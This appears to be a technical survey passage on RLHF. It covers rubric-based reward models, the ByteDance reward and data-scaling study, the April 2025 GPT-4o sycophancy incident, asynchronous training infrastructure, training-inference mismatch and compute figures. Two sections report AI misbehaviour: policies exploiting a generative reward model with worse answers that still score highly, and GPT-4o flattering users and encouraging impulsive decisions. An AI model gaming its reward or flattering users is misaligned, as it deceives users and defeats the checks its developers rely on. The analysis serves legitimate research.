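A rubric is a set of written scoring criteria that breaks a vague question about quality into smaller ones. For the opportunity cost prompt, the criteria might be that the answer names the alternative someone gives up, uses an example a teenager would recognise and stays within the word limit. An answer can meet all three and still contain a false statement, because the rubric doesn't include accuracy. Nemotron 3 Super uses fixed rubrics to score complex instructions. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA replaced the generative reward model's overall score with the average of its scores on each rubric. It also began comparing every answer with one fixed answer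 from Google's Gemma 4, instead of using a ring. NVIDIA doesn't report a separate result for each change, so their individual benefits are unknown.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek measured the benefit of written criteria more directly. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-GRM, to write its own criteria for each prompt, assess the answers against them and score each answer from 1 to 10. During reinforcement learning, the model received a reward of 1 if it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. Training it without the criteria lowered its average benchmark score from 69.9 to 67.5.

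The quality of the criteria matters too. In an early test on difficult chat questions, GPT-4o scored 76.1 without criteria and 75.9 with criteria it had written. When the team kept only criteria that had led to correct verdicts, the score rose to 77.8.

The model can also judge the same answers several times, writing new criteria each time, and add up the scores. A second reward model can discard the half of the judgements that look least reliable. The table compares these methods with a standard Bradley-Terry reward model that the team trained from the same language model on compatible data.

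| Scorer | RewardBench | Human preference (PPE) | Correctness (PPE) | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| Same, after discarding half | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

A single written judgement gains only 1.3 points on average, and the ordinary reward model still scores higher on correctness than even 32 judgements. On RewardBench, 32 judgements roughly matched a single one from a 671-billion-parameter model trained in the same way. Using the smaller model 32 times saves memory but not computation, because the larger model uses only about 37 billion parameters for each token. Scoring 16 answers separately with 32 judgements each would take 512 judgements per prompt.

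These results come from reward-model benchmarks. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek leave using their model in reinforcement learning to future work. A reward model that scores better on benchmarks may not train a better policy, as Raychev and colleagues' creative-writing experiments showed.

### ByteDance's comparison of three kinds of reward

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tracked how long different rewards remained useful during training. The team, at ByteDance, trained policies with about 25 and 150 billion parameters using PPO. It used the smaller policy for most of the detailed comparisons. The type of reward depended on the task:

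- Verifiers checked some reasoning tasks directly, for example by running code. Test scores on these tasks improved throughout training.
- For other reasoning tasks, a generative reward model compared the policy's answer with the known correct answer. Test scores improved until about step 2,800.
- Tasks such as creative writing have no correct answer. Here a Bradley-Terry reward model picked the best of N answers from the SFT model, and the generative reward model compared the policy's answer with that one. Test scores improved until about step 2,100 and then fell.

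This order makes sense because a policy can more easily fool a judge that has no correct answer to check against. But the team didn't score the same tasks in all three ways. Creative writing might stop improving earlier than coding under any reward, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from the scorer. A cleaner test would train the same policy on one set of maths problems, once with each kind of reward.

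The team also tested how each scorer handled small differences by collecting five answers to each prompt and measuring how many edits would turn one into another. Verifiers, and the generative reward model when it was given the correct answer, could score nearly identical texts very differently, as maths requires. When the generative reward model wasn't given the correct answer, its scores mostly reflected large differences in wording. Shen and colleagues suspect that a policy that learns these coarse differences early produces less varied answers and is less able to learn finer differences later.

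The study began after the team added about five million new training prompts (a figure caption gives six million) to its original one million and the policy did no better. On roughly 90% of the new prompts, the generative reward model scored the policy's answer above 0.5, meaning that it rated that answer above the reference. Researchers read these answers and found that many exploited the reward model and were worse than the reference. The problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

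The team's remedy, Pre-PPO, keeps only the new prompts with the lowest scores. Because typical scores differ between subjects, the method normalises them within each subject before selecting the bottom 10%. That leaves about 500,000 new prompts, which the team combined with the original million. The team selected the new prompts using the smaller policy and reused the selection for the larger one to save compute.

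For the first 2,000 steps, the smaller policy did about as well with Pre-PPO as with the original prompts alone. Between steps 2,000 and 4,000, the policy trained with Pre-PPO kept improving, while the one trained on the original prompts levelled off. A small laboratory that stopped at step 2,000 would have concluded that prompt selection has no effect.

Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts made the results worse. Shen and colleagues conclude that good prompts are scarce, but adding more new prompts also reduced the influence of the original ones. New prompts made up about a third of the data at the 10% setting, half at 20% and more than two-thirds at 50%. A run with a randomly chosen 10% of the new prompts would help show how much the selection itself contributed.

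The filter also removed some useful prompts. Restoring the maths and logic prompts it had excluded slightly improved overall performance, so the main damage seems to have come from high-scoring prompts for creative writing and role-play.

The full method also changes the order of training, starting with coding prompts, gradually adding maths and then moving to the complete mixture. This order lets the policy make progress on tasks with reliable rewards before it begins to exploit weaker rewards.

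| Policy and test | Original prompts, PPO | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller policy, standard test | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| Larger policy, standard test | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| Smaller policy, harder test | 23.9 | 25.1 |
| Larger policy, harder test | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Larger policy, human ratings | 64.4 | 67.6 |

For the larger policy on the harder test, Pre-PPO alone reached 35.1, so the new training order added only 0.3 points. The overall gain in human ratings was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but among individual subjects, only the gains in science and maths were. Raters also noticed more problems with how code was displayed. The gains are modest but appear at both model sizes, which is some evidence that the method would work in other large runs.

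### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In ByteDance's system, each task had its own kind of reward. OpenAI rates each answer using several signals, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

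The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

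A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had attributed the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. It described thumbs ratings as a normal part of training, not new in this update. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, but neither gives the signal's weight or explains how OpenAI turned a rating into a reward.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results looked good across maths, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI also ran an A/B test comparing the new model with the old one, and the small group of users who got the new model seemed to like it.

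The A/B test was a poor check on this reward because OpenAI's A/B metrics also include thumbs ratings. If users give flattering responses a thumbs-up, flattery raises both the training reward and the test result. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded positively.

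Adding a useful signal can therefore make a model worse by reducing the influence of another signal. How much the ratings contributed here is harder to determine, because the update also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose an honest answer normally scores 0.5 reward points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.2 towards flattery. Tested separately, each change would leave the honest answer ahead by 0.3, but all three together would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train the same update with and without them, and it has not published such a comparison.

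OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also said it would treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

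## Running generation, scoring and training together

In RLHF, the policy has to generate its training texts during the run, and other models have to score them before the policy can learn from them, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains one model on existing texts. Generation, scoring and training use hardware differently, so some of it is often idle until another job finishes. Developers can reduce this idle time in several ways, but some of them distort the probabilities that each update relies on, which can make the run collapse.

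### Memory for a 70-billion-parameter PPO run

PPO trains the policy and the value network, and also keeps the frozen reference and reward models in memory. Each trained parameter takes about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the optimiser, which keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages based on its gradient. Each frozen parameter takes 2 bytes. The table assumes all four models have 70 billion parameters.

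| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 1,120 GB |
| Value network | 16 | 1,120 GB |
| Reference model | 2 | 140 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 140 GB |
| Total | | 2,520 GB |

This takes 32 GPUs with 80 GB each, not counting the intermediate results that training stores. Supervised fine-tuning of the same policy needs 1,120 GB, or 14 GPUs. GRPO has no value network, so its total is 1,400 GB. Shrinking the reward model and value network to 7 billion parameters each would reduce PPO's total to 1,386 GB.

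Generation needs its own memory to cache some results for every earlier token, so that the software doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. For a 70-billion-parameter model built like Llama 3, the cache takes about 0.33 MB per token. Sixty-four answers of 8,000 tokens each would need 168 GB, which is more than the policy's weights take up.

Training and generation also need different software. Training can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, but generation must produce them one at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang et al., 2024) compared the generation speed of vLLM, a popular generation program, with that of Hugging Face's Transformers, a popular training library. vLLM was 12 times faster with a 7-billion-parameter model and answers of only 128 tokens, and the speedup was greater for larger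 models.

Most developers therefore run the policy in two programs and copy the new weights from the trainer to the generator after an update. According to Lambert, open-source tools commonly connect the two with Ray, a library that coordinates processes across many machines. OpenRLHF and veRL both do this. veRL, which came out of the HybridFlow paper, can also switch the same GPUs between training and generation. Noukhovitch and colleagues warn that switching takes time and that the generation software still occupies some GPU memory during training.

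### One training step in order

In a synchronous design, each stage waits for the previous one to finish. This example uses invented times and separate GPUs for generation and training. The generator writes 64 answers at once, at 50 tokens per second each. Sixty answers stop at 1,000 tokens, and the other four run to 8,000.

| Seconds | Work | Idle hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | The policy writes all 64 answers | Training GPUs |
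| 20–160 | The policy finishes the four long answers | Training GPUs and most of the generator's capacity |
| 160–170 | The frozen models and value network score the answers | Generation GPUs |
| 170–210 | The trainer updates the policy and value network | Generation GPUs |
| 210–215 | The trainer copies the new weights to the generator | Most of both |

Four long answers delay the whole run by 140 seconds. Over the whole generation stage, the generator uses only 18% of its capacity. Using one set of GPUs for generation, scoring and training would avoid leaving separate training GPUs idle, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for the long answers.

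The reward stage can also cause delays, especially when a generative reward model has to write assessments or a coding task requires running software tests.

GRPO makes the problem worse because it can't calculate an answer's advantage until the rest of its group is finished. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a hidden synchronisation barrier. In the example, one answer in 16 is long. If long answers occur at random, 64% of groups of 16 will contain at least one, so most groups will have to wait for a long answer even if the system handles each group separately.

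### Overlapping generation and training

An asynchronous design lets the generator write the next batch while the trainer works on the previous one. In the example, a step would take about 165 seconds instead of 215, because the 50 seconds of scoring and updating would overlap with generation. The generator could also start new prompts as soon as short answers finish. Each batch would then need only about 29 seconds of the generator's full capacity, and training would become the slower stage. A new update could start roughly every 55 seconds, nearly four times as often as in the synchronous design. But a long answer takes 160 seconds to write, so the trainer would update the policy two or three times before receiving it.

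Noukhovitch and colleagues compared the two designs on real tasks. Their asynchronous version always trained on answers from one update earlier.

| Policy | Task | Speed gain | Quality compared with synchronous training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8B | Summarising Reddit posts | 25% | Same win rate and KL divergence |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Following instructions | About 40% | Equal, as judged by GPT-4 |
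| Rho, 1B | Grade-school maths | 68% | Same accuracy |

These gains come partly from faster generation software, not only from overlap. In the summarisation test, the synchronous run used the Transformers library for both generation and training on four GPUs, while the asynchronous run generated with vLLM on one GPU and trained on the other three. A synchronous run with vLLM would have been a stronger baseline. The same caution applies to speed claims for newer asynchronous systems such as AReaL and PipelineRL, because a system can look several times faster if the synchronous version it is compared with generates text slowly.

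The best split of GPUs depends on which stage is slower. When generation was the bottleneck, Noukhovitch and colleagues used the spare training time to update the policy two or three times on each batch. Policies with 410 million and 1 billion parameters reached higher win rates from the same number of answers. However, they found that such optimisations reduced performance somewhat.

Training can overlap with generation to some extent without using old answers. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a system in which the trainer processes answers as they arrive, while the generator is still writing the rest of the batch. Every answer in the batch comes from the current policy, so the data stays on-policy. In the example, most of the training would happen during generation, but the 160-second wait for the longest answer would remain.

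Lambert notes that fully asynchronous training can also make it easier to spread a run across several data centres, if the generator needs new weights less often. The generator then uses an older policy for longer, so the designs that reduce waiting the most also tend to train on the oldest answers.

### The cost of learning from older answers

Training on old answers improves the policy less because they contain an earlier policy's mistakes instead of the current one's. Old preference pairs are less useful for training a reward model for the same reason.

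To measure the effect on a summarisation task, Noukhovitch and colleagues had the policy generate $N$ small batches of answers at a time and made one update on each batch. At $N=1$, every update used fresh answers. At $N=64$, the last update in each round used answers from a policy 63 updates old, and the 256-update run collected fresh answers only four times. A 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model scored the results.

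PPO's win rate fell as $N$ grew, although $N=2$ was almost as good as $N=1$. Every setting followed about the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, but runs with older answers moved along it more slowly. Older answers therefore mainly increased the number of training steps PPO needed to reach a given win rate, without increasing the KL divergence at that win rate.

PPO did best with fresh answers, but online DPO did much better with old ones and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N=64$. Online DPO compares two answers to each prompt, whereas PPO used one. Fine-tuning the policy on the better of two answers also did badly with old data, so online DPO's advantage may come from learning from the contrast between a good answer and a bad one, not just from having a second answer.

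Larger policies tolerated old answers better. With online DPO and a 410-million-parameter reward model, the smallest policy (410 million parameters) ended far from its best result at $N=16$ and $N=32$. The 2.8-billion-parameter policy stayed close to its best even at $N=64$. Enlarging the reward model reduced over-optimisation but did not make policies more tolerant of old answers. A small laboratory could therefore find that asynchronous training hurts its policy, even though the same delay would do little harm to a larger one. But this trend was tested at only three sizes, all below 3 billion parameters, and only on short summaries.

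Age in updates is an incomplete measure because a policy moves further per update at a higher learning rate, the number that sets the size of each step. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on maths problems at different learning rates, sending new weights to the generator every 8, 16 or 32 updates. Both model sizes gave the same results. The table shows the update at which the training reward suddenly dropped.

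| Learning rate | New weights every 8 updates | Every 16 | Every 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| $2\times10^{-7}$ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

A run was stable if the interval multiplied by the learning rate was at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$, and collapsed if the product was $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more. Doubling the interval therefore halved the highest learning rate that worked. Whatever the interval, the runs that collapsed all did so when the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate reached $3.2\times10^{-5}$. The perfect match is partly due to coarse measurement, since the team could record a collapse only when the generator received new weights.

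A lower learning rate can thus delay a collapse without preventing it. With new weights every 32 updates, reducing the rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ postponed failure from update 32 to update 320, so a run stopped at update 200 would have looked stable. At $8\times10^{-8}$, the 3-billion-parameter policy was still stable after about 1,400 updates. A test with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 showed the same inverse relation between learning rate and collapse time, but each collapse came after twice as many updates. Most settings had only one run, and Song and colleagues used plain GRPO without correcting for old answers.

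One possible correction is importance sampling, which multiplies an answer's effect on the update by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it. This is correct on average, but a few answers can receive very large weights. If four answers have weights $w$ of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 9, the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is about 1.2, so the update is based almost entirely on one answer.

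Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a fall in effective sample size predicts noisier updates. Their method lowers the learning rate when effective sample size falls, and they report stable training on answers up to 128 steps old. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method designed for old answers can match or beat GRPO on competition maths and coding. The algorithm and learning rate therefore matter as much as the age of the answers. The maths and coding evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, so Noukhovitch and colleagues' summarisation and chat experiments remain the more direct guide to RLHF.

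### Different probabilities from the same weights

Even with fresh answers, the generator and the trainer can disagree about how likely the policy was to write them. For a token $y_t$ that follows the text $h_t$, the mismatch is the ratio

$$k_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_t\mid h_t)},$$

where both programs use the same weights. The ratio should be exactly 1. It often isn't, because computers round numbers and the two programs add them in different orders. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding another 1 still gives 256, but adding the two ones first gives 258. A language model performs billions of such operations.

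Small errors in token probabilities compound when they all have the same sign. If the trainer gives each token 0.1% more probability than the generator, the ratio of their probabilities for a 2,000-token answer is $1.001^{2000}$, or about 7.4. For 8,192 tokens, it is about 3,600. Independent errors of the same size, equally likely to be positive or negative, would mostly cancel and typically change the 2,000-token ratio by only about 4.5%. Many algorithms correct each token separately without multiplying the ratios, so they avoid the factor of 7.4 but don't correct for the mismatch over the whole answer.

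Some individual errors are also large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the two programs on a maths answer from Qwen3-8B. The programs agreed closely on most words, but after "The problem states", the generator produced "that", while the trainer assigned a higher probability to a colon and a line break. In a separate training run, the average difference was small, but for some tokens one program's probability was about 2.7 times the other's.

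PPO and GRPO use the probability the policy gave each token when generating it. The trainer can recompute this probability, so that the ratio between the new and old policies starts at 1, as it should in PPO. But the recomputed probability isn't the one the generator used. Using the generator's probability instead fixes this, but the trainer still computes the update from its own version of the policy. An update that improves this version may not improve the generator's answers.

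### What makes runs collapse

Three papers from 2026 address this mismatch, one by removing it, another by lowering the learning rate and the third by limiting the mismatch's effect on the update.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. It uses the same model code as the trainer and fixes the order of every sum, which makes it somewhat slower. The team compared it with vLLM in otherwise identical runs. They first trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The algorithm was REINFORCE, a simple method that makes one update per batch and doesn't limit the probability ratio. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the validation reward fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the training reward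 reached 0.753 and the validation reward reached 0.534.

The team then trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 with GRPO. VeXact kept the training reward near 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, the reward dropped from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and later fell to almost zero. Using the generator's own probabilities avoided the final crash but not the fall to about 0.4. In the run with recomputed probabilities, estimates of KL divergence still looked normal while the reward was already falling. This is good evidence that mismatch alone can trigger collapse, at least at these learning rates, and runs with three random seeds supported the same conclusion.

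Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the problem as one of optimisation in *Beyond Precision*. They trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on maths. At a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the 4-billion-parameter run collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch began to grow. A rate of $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small. This suggests that the mismatch is more than background rounding noise, which shouldn't depend on the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues suspect that large updates push the weights into regions where rounding errors have more effect.

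Their remedy halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. Early in training, the average answer length suddenly tripled or more, and the team bases the interval on when this happens. For the smaller model, the jump came near step 110. Halving the rate every 125 or 204 steps prevented collapse, while halving it every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. For the larger model, the jump came at step 90, and halving the rate every 160 steps worked best. The team recommends an interval of about 1.8 times the step of the jump, but this number comes from two models with three intervals tried on each, and the team doesn't report repeat runs.

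FP16, a 16-bit format with finer rounding than bf16, did not prevent collapse in the test. Most versions of importance sampling also failed eventually. The exception was truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by $k_t$ but caps the multiplier at 2.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the source of the largest errors. At each layer, a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts it chooses, which affects all later layers. In a Qwen1.5 mixture-of-experts model, the two programs chose different experts at an average of 3.7 of 24 layers.

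The probabilities that the two programs gave to likely next tokens differed by a factor of more than 1.6 in 9.9% of cases, compared with 0.003% for a similar model without experts. The share rose to 18% where the programs used different experts at seven or more layers, and was 4.5% where they used the same experts at every layer. The differences in that last group must come from another cause or from different expert choices earlier in the text.

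Yu and colleagues then changed the cap on the importance weight. They rewrote the ratio as

$$k_t=p_t+(1-p_t)\,e^{\varepsilon_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the trainer's probability for the token and $\varepsilon_t$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds. If $e^{\varepsilon_t}$ is 3, a token with $p_t=0.2$ has a ratio of 2.6, while one with $p_t=0.99$ has a ratio of only 1.02. A fixed cap of 2 reduces the first and leaves the second alone, although the programs disagree equally about both. Their method instead limits $e^{\varepsilon_t}$ to 3.3, with a looser limit for tokens to which the trainer gives a probability above 99.5%. In this example, the ratio caps are 2.84 and 1.023. Neither token exceeds its cap.

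This method had the highest average accuracy on all three mixture-of-experts models tested, but most of the gains were modest. On the Qwen1.5 model, the average was 34.8%, compared with 31.0% without correction and 34.2% with the best alternative. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was 69.9%, compared with 68.3% without correction. A badly chosen correction was much worse than no correction. With a fixed cap of 1.13, the Qwen1.5 model's average fell to 8.9%, from 28.9% before training.

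| | *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* | Zhang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3 4B and 8B base models | Three mixture-of-experts models |
| Training task | Maths | Maths | Grade-school maths |
| Remedy | Remove the mismatch | Lower the learning rate | Limit large importance weights |
| Main evidence | Collapse avoided | Collapse avoided | Higher accuracy |
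| Repeats | Three seeds for GRPO on the 1.7B model | None reported | Three seeds |

The first two findings are compatible. Mismatch may start a collapse only when updates are large enough to amplify it. If so, either removing the mismatch or lowering the learning rate would prevent the collapse. Testing this would take four runs of the same model, with and without mismatch at both a constant and a falling learning rate. None of the three papers reports that test.

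Song and colleagues' results also suggest that lowering the learning rate may only delay collapse. Zhang and colleagues' constant-rate run collapsed after 300 steps at $10^{-6}$. At $10^{-7}$, the learning rates would add up to the same total only after 3,000 steps, so a run that was stable for 1,500 steps could still collapse later. Zhang and colleagues' falling schedule is easier to test because it reaches that total at about step 400. However, Song and colleagues studied old answers rather than rounding errors, so their rule may not apply here.

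Yu and colleagues' evidence is more about accuracy than collapse. Their uncorrected Qwen3-30B-A3B runs finished slightly above the starting model, whereas the VeXact team's vLLM run with the same model collapsed. The VeXact team used a different algorithm, harder problems and answers of up to 20,480 tokens. Any of these could explain the different results, and errors can build up more over longer answers.

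All three papers use verifiable rewards, so it is unknown how often mismatch ruins preference training. It may matter less when answers are short. The same 0.1% bias that multiplies the probability of a 2,000-token answer by 7.4 changes that of a 50-token summary by only 5%. A small summarisation project could therefore run without trouble on software that would fail on long reasoning. When a run does go wrong, the training reward can help identify the cause. It usually keeps rising during over-optimisation, but it fell in these collapses. A developer who sees the reward fall should compare the two programs' probabilities before blaming the reward model.

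## How much compute is used and what it buys

Developers publish few figures for the compute they use in reinforcement learning, and the clearest one for preference training is still OpenAI's from 2022. Ouyang and colleagues report that PPO on the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day.) Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so PPO used about 1.6% as much compute as pretraining. Some of the PPO compute went to training on ordinary pretraining text, which OpenAI mixed into the updates to keep the model from getting worse at other tasks.

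### Disclosures from 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H800s to train R1-Zero, a version of R1 that skipped supervised fine-tuning and learned from verifiable rewards. That is 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

Three reports from smaller developers give figures for 2026. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 235,000 A100 GPU-hours for pretraining and 4,000 for all post-training, only part of which can be reinforcement learning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning run behind the released model, about 17,200 for supervised fine-tuning, and 35,100 for continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model on more text. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 1,697 GPU-hours for training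 two models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, on verifiable rewards, and 327 for their continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation combined.

| Year | Model | Reinforcement learning | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | InstructGPT, 175B | 60 petaflop/s-days | Pretraining, 3,640 | 1.6% |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours | Pretraining | 3.75% |
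| 2026 | EngGPT2 | At most 4,000 GPU-hours | Pretraining, 235,000 | At most 1.7% |
| 2026 | Indic model | 763 GPU-hours | Continued pretraining, 35,100 | 2.2% |
| 2026 | Cantonese models | 1,697 GPU-hours | All other stages, 327 | 519% |

The last ratio is large because the Cantonese developers started from existing models and count only their own work. A small laboratory that also starts from existing models may well use most of its compute on reinforcement learning, even though that amount would be tiny compared with the original pretraining. Failed attempts raised the Cantonese total from 1,697 to 2,472 GPU-hours. The Indic figure leaves out discarded runs, retries and tests, so getting to a working run took more compute than reported.

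GPU-hours also overstate reinforcement learning's share of compute, because it uses less of the hardware's capacity than pretraining does. EngGPT2's chips ran at 21% of their peak speed in pretraining and well below 10% in post-training. Post-training took 1.7% as many GPU-hours as pretraining but, calculated from the report's numbers, only about 0.65% as many operations. DeepSeek's 3.75% is measured in GPU-hours and OpenAI's 1.6% in operations, so the two may be closer than they look.

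Developers of closed models mostly report compute as a multiple of what an earlier model used. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, and a similar jump from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. Readers can't work out from such a multiple how much compute either model used, or how the developer divided it between human preferences and verifiable rewards. The increase could have gone entirely into training on maths and code, so nobody outside the companies can say whether preference training has grown for current commercial models.

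### Learned rewards with policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, is the most direct study of how extra compute affects training with a learned reward. The team trained more than 20 models, with policies of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters, though most experiments used a 9-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of 9 or 32 billion. The reward model learned from human preference pairs and from maths and code answers marked right or wrong, so the results concern learned rewards in general more than human preferences. Most of the tests measure reasoning.

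The table gives the 9-billion-parameter policy's average score on five benchmarks of maths, science, coding and general knowledge. Before reinforcement learning, the average was 50.7.

| Reward model | Answers per prompt | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 4 | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| 9B | 16 | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| 32B | 4 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| 32B | 16 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

PPO raised the average score by between 1.6 and 2.9 points, but the effect varied by test. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model and 16 answers per prompt, PPO raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 48.2 to 53.3. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 71.4 to 69.4.

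PPO and GRPO reached nearly the same average score. GRPO moved the policy further from its starting point and made answers longer. To keep it stable, the team had to shrink negative rewards so that bad answers had less effect on the update. GRPO usually maintained MMLU performance better than PPO.

Sampling more answers per prompt helped most between one and four. Going from four to 16 added 0.7 points under PPO with the small reward model and 0.1 with the large one. A larger reward model was the better purchase. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and six for each token it trains on. Under GRPO, replacing the 9-billion-parameter reward model with the 32-billion one then adds about 43% to the cost of each answer and gained 1.6 points at four answers per prompt. Quadrupling the answers quadruples the cost and gained 1.1.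 (This ignores the cost of training the larger reward model.)

Extra compute helped least on AlignBench, the test closest to ordinary RLHF. AlignBench is a Chinese benchmark of how well answers serve users, and the team had removed its maths and reasoning questions. The earlier result reversed on this test. The policy trained with the smaller reward model scored higher, and using 16 answers per prompt lowered the score markedly. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger reward model overfitted noise in the preference labels.

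Adding more training prompts helped little. The team collected over 200,000, and the reward rose steadily throughout training, but scores on MATH and the coding benchmark rose quickly and then levelled off. A developer watching only the reward would not have seen that further training was bringing little improvement on these benchmarks.

More data for the reward model helped, especially data from new prompts. The team trained reward models on 55,000 examples, made up of either five solutions to each of 11,000 maths questions or 40 solutions to each of 1,375 of those questions. The set with more questions gave better best-of-N results, and its advantage was larger at N = 64 than at N = 4. A small laboratory with a fixed labelling budget should therefore cover more questions before collecting more solutions to each.

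The team also tried process supervision, which labels each step of a solution by how often continuations from that step reach the right answer. Reward models trained this way chose better maths solutions than ordinary reward models at every size. On science and coding, which had no step labels, the results were mixed. The team did not train policies with these reward models.

### A limit of RLHF or of the reward model

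With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks shrank from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion one. Hou and colleagues call this inverse scaling and conclude that current RLHF does not scale. If that is right, RLHF helps less with every generation of models, and frontier developers would get even less from it than the modest gains small laboratories see.

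The reward model's size may partly explain why the gain shrank. A 32-billion-parameter reward model may miss mistakes that a 200-billion-parameter policy still makes, and the policy can't learn to avoid mistakes that aren't penalized. However, the gain also shrank with a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so the size difference can't be the whole explanation. A larger reward model trained on the same labels may still reproduce the errors in those labels.

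Part of the decline may come from the tests, because a stronger model has less room to improve on any benchmark. Suppose a small policy starts at 50% and gains 4.4 points, while a large one starts at 78% and gains 1.9 (the starting scores are invented). Training would have removed 8.8% of the small policy's errors and 8.6% of the large one's, about the same share.

The policy updates may also be part of the problem. Using the reward model to pick the best of several answers to each test question raised scores much more than PPO did. The reward model could evidently identify better answers than the policy learned to write through PPO. The comparison slightly favours best-of-N, though, because it gets many attempts at each test question and the trained policy gets one.

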